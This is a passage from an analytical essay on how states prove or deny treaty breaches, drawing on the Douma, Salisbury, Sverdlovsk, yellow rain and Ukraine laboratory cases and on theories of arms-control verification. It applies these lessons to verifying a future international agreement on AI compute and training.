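The inquiry found that both had breached confidentiality, but could not determine who had sent the assessment to the website. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said they were "not whistle-blowers" and that they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, the Daily Herald (2020) reported. However, one dissenter told members of the Security Council that by July 2018 the team had serious doubts that any chemical attack had taken place, according to a summary of his statement in a United Nations (2020) document.

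*OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), an Antiwar.com article, correctly objected that the inquiry had not addressed the substance of the leaks. An inspector's limited access is a reason to give his conclusions less weight, but it doesn't affect whether a cylinder fits through a hole. The IIT answered point by point in January 2023, more than three and a half years after the leak. In the meantime, Syria had sent the OPCW a list of questions about the inquiry and asked it to publish them.

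Other critics went much further than the two inspectors. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* used the dispute over two cylinders to call for an independent re-examination of every OPCW investigation of alleged attacks in Syria, which widened the argument to whether the organisation could be believed at all.

### The right to judge

These objections all concern evidence, so investigators could at least try to answer them. Russia also disputed the investigating bodies' right to judge, an objection that investigators could not answer with samples.

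The Security Council created the joint UN-OPCW mechanism in 2015 to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. Its mandate was due to expire in November 2017. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October, arguing that the Council should first read the mechanism's next report. Two days later the mechanism held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Russia rejected the report, complaining among other things that the investigators had not visited the site, and vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, on 16 and 17 November.

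The complaint about the site visit was a fair objection to the evidence, and the Council could have answered it by ordering a visit. Instead, the vetoes left no international body with a mandate to say who had carried out an attack. Analysts whom the IIT consulted noticed that reports of chemical attacks rose in the following months, but they called this only a possible correlation. The government's offensive in eastern Ghouta also began in that period.

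On 10 April 2018, three days after the attack at Douma, Russia vetoed an American proposal for a replacement. In June, the OPCW's member states voted to have the Secretariat identify perpetrators itself, which led to the IIT. Russia said that this decision exceeded the organisation's legal powers. It repeated this in 2022, when the Secretariat asked it for information on Douma, and said that the treaty's duty to cooperate therefore did not apply. Syria did not reply to a similar request. In Russia's view, only the Security Council, where Russia could veto any finding, could attribute an attack to a state.

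A government that rejects the investigators' authority has a reason to withhold evidence from them. Syria and Russia called the IIT illegal and did not cooperate with its Douma investigation, but still maintained that the attack was staged, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

### Salisbury

Even a chemical much rarer than chlorine can leave room for denial. On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. The OPCW took its own samples and confirmed the identification in April, but it did not say who had made or used the agent.

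Russia denied involvement, and its officials and state media offered many other explanations. The Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman suggested the agent could have come from Britain, Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Sweden or the United States. Others claimed that Britain had staged the poisoning to damage Russia's reputation or distract from Brexit. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, the incapacitating agent BZ. The OPCW explained that its own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to test the analysts. In September, two men whom Britain had charged with the attack told the Russian broadcaster RT that they had gone to Salisbury as tourists to see the cathedral.

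These explanations cannot all be true, and most of them do not weaken the evidence. One had some force, because a Soviet chemist had published Novichok formulas in a 2008 book, so a well-equipped laboratory elsewhere could in principle have made the agent. Britain's case against Russia therefore relied heavily on travel records and camera footage of the two men. Despite the denials, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats in March 2018, before the OPCW had confirmed anything.

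### What Syria's new government revealed

Accusers gained rare access to an accused government's files in Syria after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria's representative told the Security Council that by May 2026 the new authorities had arranged 32 visits to suspected chemical weapons sites and given the OPCW more than 60,000 pages of documents. That month an OPCW team found a significant quantity of undeclared chemical weapons and related materials, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. These included rockets of the type used at Ghouta in August 2013, in the deadliest chemical attack of the war.

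The find confirms the breach of the ban on development, which the new authorities acknowledged the next month when they amended Syria's declaration. It also bears on who carried out the Ghouta attack. United Nations investigators found in 2013 that surface-to-surface rockets had carried the sarin, but they had no mandate to say who fired them, and Syria and Russia blamed the opposition. Finding rockets of the same type in the old government's hidden stocks makes that claim much harder to believe, but it does not show who fired the rockets at Ghouta, because fighters sometimes capture weapons.

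The rockets prove very little about Douma, because that attack used chlorine in industrial cylinders. They make it more likely that the old government was lying about its chemical weapons in general, but they add nothing to the evidence from the two buildings. A written order or a loading record would be more useful, because it could corroborate what two sources told the IIT. They said that officers at Dumayr airbase discussed using chlorine munitions on the evening of the attack, and that the commander of the Tiger Forces had requested them. The IIT could not corroborate this and did not rely on it. Such a document may not exist, though, and the Hama flight records that Syria handed over for Kafr Zeita showed no matching take-off.

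In January 2025 the news agency AFP reported that medics who had treated patients in Douma said the Assad government had pressured them into denying the attack. The IIT had already received reliable indications that medical personnel and first responders had faced threats. Such pressure matters because the denials relied heavily on witnesses. At the Security Council meeting that heard the dissenting inspector, for example, the head of a Russian foundation presented an investigation based on testimony from 15 people. The medics now live under a government hostile to Assad, so their new accounts also deserve some caution, but unlike their earlier ones, they fit the chemical evidence.

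Russia's position hardly changed, even though Syria, which had inherited the weapons, was itself confirming the accusation by May 2026. At that month's Council meeting, Russia's delegate said the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and urged those celebrating the discovery to "cool their ardour".

### Experiments on false denials

Experiments can show how many people a denial persuades, which case histories cannot, because nobody knows what people in a real case would have believed without the denial. *The Liar’s Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a true story misinformation. Participants learned about a real political scandal from a written report or a video, then read a response the researchers had invented for the politician.

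The false claims took two forms. One stressed how hard it is to know what is true when so much information is fake. The other called the story an attack by political opponents, to rally supporters. Both raised support for the politician among voters of different parties, and both worked better than apologising or staying silent. Schiff and colleagues found that the claims worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the gain in support.

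Officials used both tactics in the Syrian dispute, offering one story of staging after another and accusing the OPCW of serving the West. The difference between text and video may also matter for AI agreements, since logs and power records are much closer to a written report than to a film of the act. But a video of a politician shows the culprit, while the Douma videos showed victims and a cylinder. Viewers had to infer the helicopter and its crew, so Syria could accept that the footage existed and still call the scene staged. AI-generated video has also become far more convincing since these experiments, and viewers may now find it easier to dismiss a real recording.

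Domestic scandals are an imperfect guide to treaty disputes for other reasons too. Survey participants react within minutes to a story about somebody they may never have heard of, while governments have years, and their own intelligence services and scientists, which should make them harder to fool. Governments also have allies to protect, so a delegate at the OPCW can find the evidence convincing and still vote against acting on it. The experiments did not capture this, because they measured whether a false denial changed people's opinion of the accused.

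## Biological weapons accusations and their innocent explanations

The Assad government had to claim that somebody had staged the chemical attacks in Syria in order to deny them. A state accused of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention can often give an innocent explanation more easily. Anthrax kills livestock in many countries, fungi produce poisons naturally, and public health laboratories store dangerous germs. In 1980 the Soviet Union used an innocent explanation to hide an accident at a military plant, and scientists did not refute it until the 1990s. But innocent explanations can also be true, and governments have sometimes made accusations despite them.

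### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Early the next year, a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt reported that an explosion at a military site had released a cloud of the bacteria and killed about a thousand people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. In March 1980, the US embassy asked Moscow what had happened. The Soviet government replied within days that people had eaten meat from infected animals, sold privately in violation of veterinary rules.

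The Soviet explanation, that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, fitted most of what outsiders knew. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on the outbreak, set out the case for it in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988). The Soviet Union had reported 2,607 outbreaks of anthrax in livestock between 1971 and 1980, and the Sverdlovsk region had a long history of them. In 1927 an outbreak that doctors traced to sausage had killed 27 people in another Soviet city, Yaroslavl. A Soviet legal journal had described the prosecution of two people for selling the bad meat in Sverdlovsk. Doctors could not settle the question from symptoms either, because inhaled and eaten anthrax make people ill through the same toxin and look much alike.

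Even the timing of the cases seemed to support the contaminated meat explanation. New cases appeared for about six weeks, whereas doctors believed that inhaled anthrax made people ill within two to six days. American analysts who were sure there had been a leak had to suppose that the later victims had eaten contaminated beef.

In 1988 Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak toured the United States and showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. They said that 79 of their 96 patients had caught anthrax by eating it. Meselson, an independent expert who had questioned the doctors himself, found this false account plausible and accepted it for the time being. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it, though he and his colleagues still wanted more data and kept asking to visit the city.

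### Mapping the victims against the wind

In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up at the end of 1991, a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, as saying that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Yeltsin was well placed to know because he had run the Sverdlovsk region for the Communist Party in 1979. But he gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee soon expressed doubt. Meselson's team finally reached the city that June and returned in August 1993.

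The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues pieced the cases together from other sources (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). They used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families, interviews with relatives and survivors, gravestones, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The autopsy notes indicated that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

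Investigators knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Nine of the 66 normally lived and worked outside the strip, but five of those had attended army reserve classes that week at a base inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. If the reservists caught the disease at the base, it must have been in those few days.

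The team then obtained weather records for the city's airport from an archive in Colorado. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month. When the team extended the strip beyond the city, it passed through six villages where livestock had died of anthrax, the farthest 50 kilometres away.

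Contaminated meat sickens people wherever it is sold, so it is very hard to see why the victims' workplaces would line up with one day's wind, downwind of a military laboratory. The timing of the animal deaths no longer supported the Soviet account either. Some documents mention animal losses before the first human case, but the earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax came on 5 April, a day after that case.

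Meselson and colleagues also argued that a single day's exposure could produce six weeks of cases, because experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing illness. They also faced the objection that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the compound. They replied that a cloud widens as it thins. By their calculation, the dose along the centre of the plume fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four. They could not explain why none of the patients they traced was younger than 24.

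The map showed where the anthrax came from, but not whether the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty allows defensive research, and officials at the compound said they had been working on a vaccine. The amount released therefore mattered, because a weapons plant makes far more anthrax than a laboratory needs.

Meselson and colleagues estimated the weight of anthrax spores released at Sverdlovsk from deaths at a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2% of the workers died. They began with a US military estimate that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them. If susceptibility varies as widely in humans as it did in a large experiment on monkeys, nine spores would kill 2% of those who inhaled them. According to their model of the plume, a worker there would have inhaled roughly two of every billion spores released, so a dose of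 nine implies a release of about four billion, weighing a few milligrams. Other assumptions about susceptibility gave a figure 150 times higher, nearly a gram.

American weapons specialists thought even a gram was an absurdly low estimate of the anthrax released and argued for pounds. Former insiders supported them. Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet programme before he defected, said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Others from the programme said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent. Yeltsin had already told President George Bush in February 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. Epidemiologists had found the source, but establishing the violation took admissions from Yeltsin and former insiders.

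### What the genes added

Pathologists had preserved tissue from the victims, and in 1998 a genetic study of samples from 11 of them suggested that they contained several strains of the bacterium. This looked like evidence of a laboratory source, because natural outbreaks usually involve a single strain. But Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the Russian defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, used the same finding to deny the accident. In an interview that Wampler and Blanton reproduce, he asked how one exploding bomb could have contained four strains. He favoured the explanation that somebody had spread the anthrax to discredit the institute. He also said that nobody at the military base had fallen ill, although the official list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19.

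Later work made the mixture look less important. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) found signs of one dominant strain, and every sample that gave a result carried the same rare mutation. The strain belongs to a group common in Europe and Asia, which is consistent with Alibek's account that the Soviet weapons strain came from a rodent in the city of Kirov in the 1950s.

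Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered almost the whole anthrax genome from the tissue of two victims. They found no mixture of strains in these two victims, though they could not exclude one in others. They found no sign of genetic engineering or selection for drug resistance. They inferred that the programme had chosen a suitable natural strain and altered it as little as possible, because anthrax tends to lose its virulence when laboratories grow it repeatedly.

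Infected cattle would also have carried a strain with a natural genome, so this result hardly distinguishes a leak from bad meat. The strain's closest relatives were two vaccine strains, which points slightly towards a laboratory but also fits the story about vaccine research. Even if outsiders had obtained the tissue in 1980 and sequenced it with today's methods, Moscow could have kept its explanation. A list of where people had been on a Monday morning eventually refuted it, but the Soviet government controlled that information until it collapsed.

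### Yellow rain

The United States was right about Sverdlovsk, but it was also making a second accusation against the Soviet Union on much weaker evidence. In the late 1970s, refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, reported attacks with a poisonous yellow substance that fell like rain. They supplied many samples, but the US government could not detect any known chemical agent in them, according to an interview with Meselson in Arms Control Today.

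In a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi (Tucker, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, 2001). The administration said that laboratories had found trichothecenes, a group of mycotoxins, in the yellow spots. ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), an overview from an American archive of diplomatic history, describes one trichothecene, T-2, as natural to cold climates. If that is right, finding it in tropical Laos would suggest that somebody had brought it there.

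Meselson and other scientists concluded that the spots were the droppings of honeybees. Bees eat pollen and defecate in flight, leaving yellow spots on leaves. This accounts for the colour and the rain but not for the toxins. Those could also be natural, because fungi can put trichothecenes into pollen without human help. A review, *Mycotoxins and Mycotoxin Producing Fungi in Pollen*, cites a Slovak study that found T-2 in every sample of bee pollen. Tests on 15 samples from Spain found none above the detection limit, so the natural level evidently varies widely from place to place, and neither result establishes what it was in Laos.

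Careful sampling should have prevented the mistake. Pollen is easy to recognise under a microscope. Once chemists had found toxin in a spot, they also needed to measure it in spots from parts of the same forests where nobody had reported an attack. Without that figure, they could only guess how strongly the toxin indicated an attack. At Kafr Zeita, the IIT's laboratories exposed brass to bleach and acid to see whether either would leave the same traces as chlorine. The yellow spots should have been given the same kind of check before Haig spoke in Berlin.

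The US government included the charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet violations, in 1984, and was still repeating it in 1987, when *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) argued that the whole story had collapsed. According to ADST, the government has never withdrawn the charge.

Some researchers still think the accusations had some basis. In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, Katz and Singer reviewed a large body of declassified evidence and concluded that it strongly supports the use of chemical or biological weapons in South-East Asia and Afghanistan in that period, although they could not reach a definitive judgement. Their conclusion is partly compatible with the bee explanation, because bee droppings explain the spots but not why refugees said that people fell ill. Disease might explain those reports, or riot-control gas, or possibly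 some chemical weapon that nobody sampled in time. Katz and Singer's hypothesis is also much broader than Haig's, since it would be true if anyone had used any such weapon. Haig's specific charge in 1981, that Moscow supplied fungal toxins which fell as yellow rain, has lost most of its physical support.

The weak accusation about yellow rain also made the stronger one about Sverdlovsk less credible. The Reagan administration presented both together as proof that Moscow was violating the convention. Wampler and Blanton think the failure of the yellow rain charge probably deepened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, since both charges came from the same intelligence agencies. The journal issue that carried Meselson's 1988 article opened with an editorial that called the evidence for both largely discredited. The editorial was wrong about Sverdlovsk, but few readers outside the intelligence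 agencies could have known that.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia spread claims about US-funded biological work in Ukraine for about a decade before invading the country in February 2022. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how Russia stepped up this campaign after the invasion, using documents it said it had recovered from captured Ukrainian laboratories. In June 2022 Russia sent Washington a list of questions, found the answers inadequate, and requested a formal consultation of the convention's members. The members had held only one before, in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading insects to attack its crops.

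Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* lists four things Russia focused on at the meeting. The first was an American patent that Russia said could have uses in biological warfare, and the second was a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. Russia also pointed to collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that, in its view, had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine. The fourth was a US Defense Department agency's funding of work in Ukraine through a programme meant to reduce biological threats.

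Much of this was real and public. The laboratories existed, and the Pentagon had funded them. But both facts would also be expected if the laboratories were doing ordinary public health work with foreign help, so they are almost no evidence of weapons. The argument about the microbes was at least of the right kind, because it identified something that an innocent laboratory supposedly would not have. Russia supported it with a working paper on which diseases Ukrainians actually suffer from, which the Russian Foreign Ministry published as *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022). But an innocent laboratory may also need samples of rare or foreign diseases, if only to recognise them when they arrive.

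The members met behind closed doors, mostly between 5 and 9 September. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that 89 member states took part and reached no consensus on the outcome. By Lentzos's count, 42 states rejected the allegations. Eight, including China, Iran and Syria, supported Russia's right to ask or thought questions remained, but none joined it in alleging a violation. Another 12 defended the convention and the consultation process without taking sides, and 25 published no view. The convention has no inspectors, so nobody could check the allegations on site.

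On 24 October Russia lodged a complaint with the Security Council, the first by any state under the convention. It proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia, investigate and report by the end of November. Its 310-page dossier contained the same information Russia had presented in September. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

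The Council voted on the resolution on 2 November. The United Nations (2022) reported that only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

Several of the ten governments that abstained were clearly not undecided. Albania's delegate had said days earlier that the meeting could have been called a briefing on nothing. Mexico thought it unrealistic for a commission to start work and report within 28 days, and Norway objected that the accuser had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. But Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said in UNifeed's *UN / Ukraine Biological Weapons* (2022) that Western countries were simply afraid of an investigation.

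### False accusation as the counterpart of plausible denial

Because lawful and banned biological work overlap, a guilty state can plausibly deny an accusation, and a false accuser can present lawful work as a trace of a weapons programme. A trace that is equally likely whether the accused is guilty or innocent has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's opinion. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that Ukraine was hosting American weapons work should still think so after reading about the laboratories. For the same reason, the United States could not have lowered that estimate by publishing more documents about ordinary research.

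To clear itself, an innocent state needs evidence that a guilty one would struggle to produce. Suppose inspectors could visit any laboratory, and would find weapons work in 80% of guilty states and no innocent ones. A clean inspection would then be one-fifth as likely for a guilty state as for an innocent one. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 4 before the inspection (a 20% probability), a clean result would lower them to 1 to 20 (about 5%). Without such inspectors, an accused state can invite foreign experts itself, but the accuser may say that the state hand-picked them or removed the evidence before they arrived.

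Under an AI agreement, a government could base a similar accusation on a rival's data centres. The buildings, the chips and perhaps the military funding would be real, and the accuser would only have to allege that they served a banned purpose. The accused would then need a way to show what it had used its chips for, preferably one that did not depend on the accuser's goodwill.

*Weapons of war or ravages of nature* (1992), a commentary on investigations of alleged attacks, points out that a strict standard of proof lets some violators escape, while a looser one condemns some innocent countries. In 1981, the public case for the American charge on Sverdlovsk consisted largely of émigré reports and circumstantial signs, while the charge on yellow rain was supported by a laboratory result. Any standard low enough to convict Moscow over Sverdlovsk, where it had committed a violation, would probably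 have wrongly convicted it over yellow rain as well.

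## Theories of why civilian uses hide breaches

Letting inspectors into every building could clear a state of a false accusation, and would make denial much harder for a guilty one. But states rarely agree to such access. Political scientists' theories of why they don't provide the main general argument that disputes over AI would be harder to settle than disputes over chemical weapons. These theories mostly concern whether states can reach arms agreements at all, so applying them to accusations under an existing agreement takes some further reasoning.

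### What inspectors see besides weapons

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse to let rivals inspect them because inspectors who can confirm compliance also learn other things, such as how best to attack the base they are visiting. Rivals therefore miss agreements that could save them the expense of an arms race. These failures are usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, a fear that inspections could remove.

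Their model has two states, one that may secretly arm and one that monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. Success always becomes known, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ. The chance that cheating comes to light in a given period is therefore

λ + τ(1 − λ)

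If λ were 5% and τ were 20%, this would be 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 24%. Wider access raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive, but it also improves the monitoring state's chances in a war. An agreement needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned against the other state than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

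After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, investigators found that the country had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. It had still kept obstructing inspections, which senior American officials took as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

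How strongly a refusal to admit inspectors suggests guilt depends on how often innocent states also refuse. Suppose that 90% of guilty states would keep inspectors out of a site. If only 10% of innocent states would do the same, a refusal is nine times as likely from a guilty state as from an innocent one, and it raises a 20% suspicion of guilt to 69%. If 60% of innocent states would refuse, because the site holds other secrets, a refusal is 1.5 times as likely from a guilty state, and the suspicion rises only to 27%. A government that keeps military and commercial secrets in the same data centres as its AI training could therefore turn inspectors away without looking much guiltier.

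The model leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal in disputes. Its monitoring can miss cheating but never flags a state that complied, so any alarm proves guilt and the accused can't plausibly deny it. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

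### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two dimensions to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, or, under a treaty, the prohibited uses from the permitted ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, verification requires closer monitoring. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

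Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet military and space programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both military and space sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its larger space rockets still stood on well-known launch pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

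Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a declassified American intelligence estimate from 1971 stressed the physical differences between the rockets. The two explanations are compatible, because physical differences help only if someone can observe them.

Peaceful spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons in the same period. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. By the 1980s, both armies and companies relied on satellites for many purposes. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might reveal too much. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

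Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. Five cases combined low distinguishability with high integration, which they call the "dead zone". Of these five, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspectors. They rated 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral.

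That record is less impressive than it looks, because the same two researchers coded the technologies and judged how well the outcomes fitted. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology also received identical codes: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is that chemical companies were used to government inspections and had few technical secrets left by the 1990s, whereas biotechnology companies were guarding new research. This is plausible, but no one could have predicted the difference from the codes alone. AI companies resemble the biotechnology companies in that they also guard new research.

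In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make rivals willing to accept an agreement, sometimes one with intensive verification.

The table below places five items on the two dimensions. The placement of missiles comes from Vaynman and Volpe. The other four are inferences from what they wrote about broader technologies.

| Item | Distinguishability | Integration | Basis for the placement |
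|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | High | Low | Their coding of long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Nerve agents | Low from outside a plant, high in a laboratory sample | Low | Inferred from their discussion of pure warfare agents |
| Chlorine | Low | Low in the armed forces, high in the economy | Inferred from their coding of chemical technology |
| Fermenters | Low | Low in the armed forces, high in the economy | Inferred from their coding of biotechnology |
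| AI chips | Low | High | Inferred from their brief coding of semiconductors and high-performance computers |

Nerve agents are the hardest to classify. Vaynman and Volpe consider military and civilian uses hard to distinguish for all chemical technology, including the deadliest. They note that sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless and odourless liquids, and that a commercial plant can switch between many products. Satellite images cannot show what such a plant is making, but a chemist can identify it from a sample. How easy sarin is to distinguish therefore depends on whether inspectors can enter the plant.

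### What the theory implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable" challenges. They expect military AI systems to look the same as civilian ones, so telling them apart would require access to their inner workings. They also expect armies and companies to build AI into so much else that states would refuse that access.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, contrasts AI with chemical and biological weapons, which it says can be observed through their facilities, while AI cannot be observed because it is software. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that arms inspectors have relied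 on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards, and that methods for examining the inside of an AI model do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that because chips have civilian uses and sarin has none, an inspector would have to ask whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. Laboratories can repeat a test for sarin and compare results, but governments that agree on everything a model did in a test could still disagree about whether that made it dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so governments might also argue about whether the test was out of date.

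A chip cluster is a means of production, not a finished weapon, so it is more like a chemical plant that can make medicines or poisons than like a chemical weapon. Chemical weapons inspectors also sometimes have to judge purpose, as the chlorine attacks in Syria showed.

Whether AI inspectors would have to judge capabilities also depends on what the treaty bans. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would then not have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but the cost to the economy would have been enormous. A compute threshold, which ignores the purpose of a training run, applies the same idea at a much lower cost. The inspector then has to establish how much computation took place and whether it was training. That is still difficult on chips that also do other work, but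 it is a question of fact that does not require agreement on what is dangerous.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to overwhelm a major military, also argues for a narrower target, accepting that control of AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which should distinguish it from most civilian work. Superintelligence would also have no place in the economy until it was built, and states could keep the training clusters separate from computers that serve the military. The paper concedes that its argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far fewer chips. Its assumption that size reveals purpose is also doubtful because, as Daley points out, one cluster may serve research, commercial products,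 intelligence agencies and military programmes.

### Better monitoring and the standard of proof

Daley argues that better instruments for checking compliance can make the problem worse, because the same analysis that detects a banned training run can also extract secrets from harmless compliance data. A series of reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages may show how reliable a country's computing supply would be in a crisis. A state must also consider what its rival could learn from the stored data years later, using more capable AI.

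Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears spying shares less data, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can speed up this loop, because each piece of data the state shares reveals more.

Political opponents can join a dispute over verification at any point, because no instrument can determine how much certainty is enough. In 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from seismologists. Opponents of the ban also warned that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but estimates of how well it would work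 depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the ones that made cheating look easiest.

For this reason Daley calls adequate verification a political settlement, and he expects similar arguments about AI. Governments would have to decide the smallest hidden training run that monitors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and with what probability. Whatever governments chose, an opponent could describe another way to cheat and call the agreement unverifiable.

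Daley writes about negotiations, but an accused state could use the same tactic in a dispute by demanding more certainty than the treaty provided for. Such demands also arise with other weapons. Daley's historical example is nuclear, and Russia kept raising new objections to the chemical evidence from Douma. The feedback loop he describes, in which AI improves both the monitoring and the spying, is more specific to AI. His prediction is reasonable, but he doesn't measure how strong the effect would be, and no AI treaty exists in which to observe it.

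### Comparing like with like

People who argue that AI breaches would be harder to prove often have in mind a secret training run and a gas attack. These differ in the kind of breach as well as the technology, since the training run breaches a limit on development and the gas attack breaches a limit on use. A fair comparison would take two use breaches or two development breaches, so that only the technology differs.

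| | Chemical weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development breach | Secret production: the plant may look civilian, but a sample of nerve agent is strong evidence | Secret training: the data centre is large, but the chips look the same whatever they have computed |
| Use breach | Gas attack: victims, residues and munitions show what happened, but often not who did it | Harmful deployment: the damage may be obvious or invisible, and the role of AI may be unclear |

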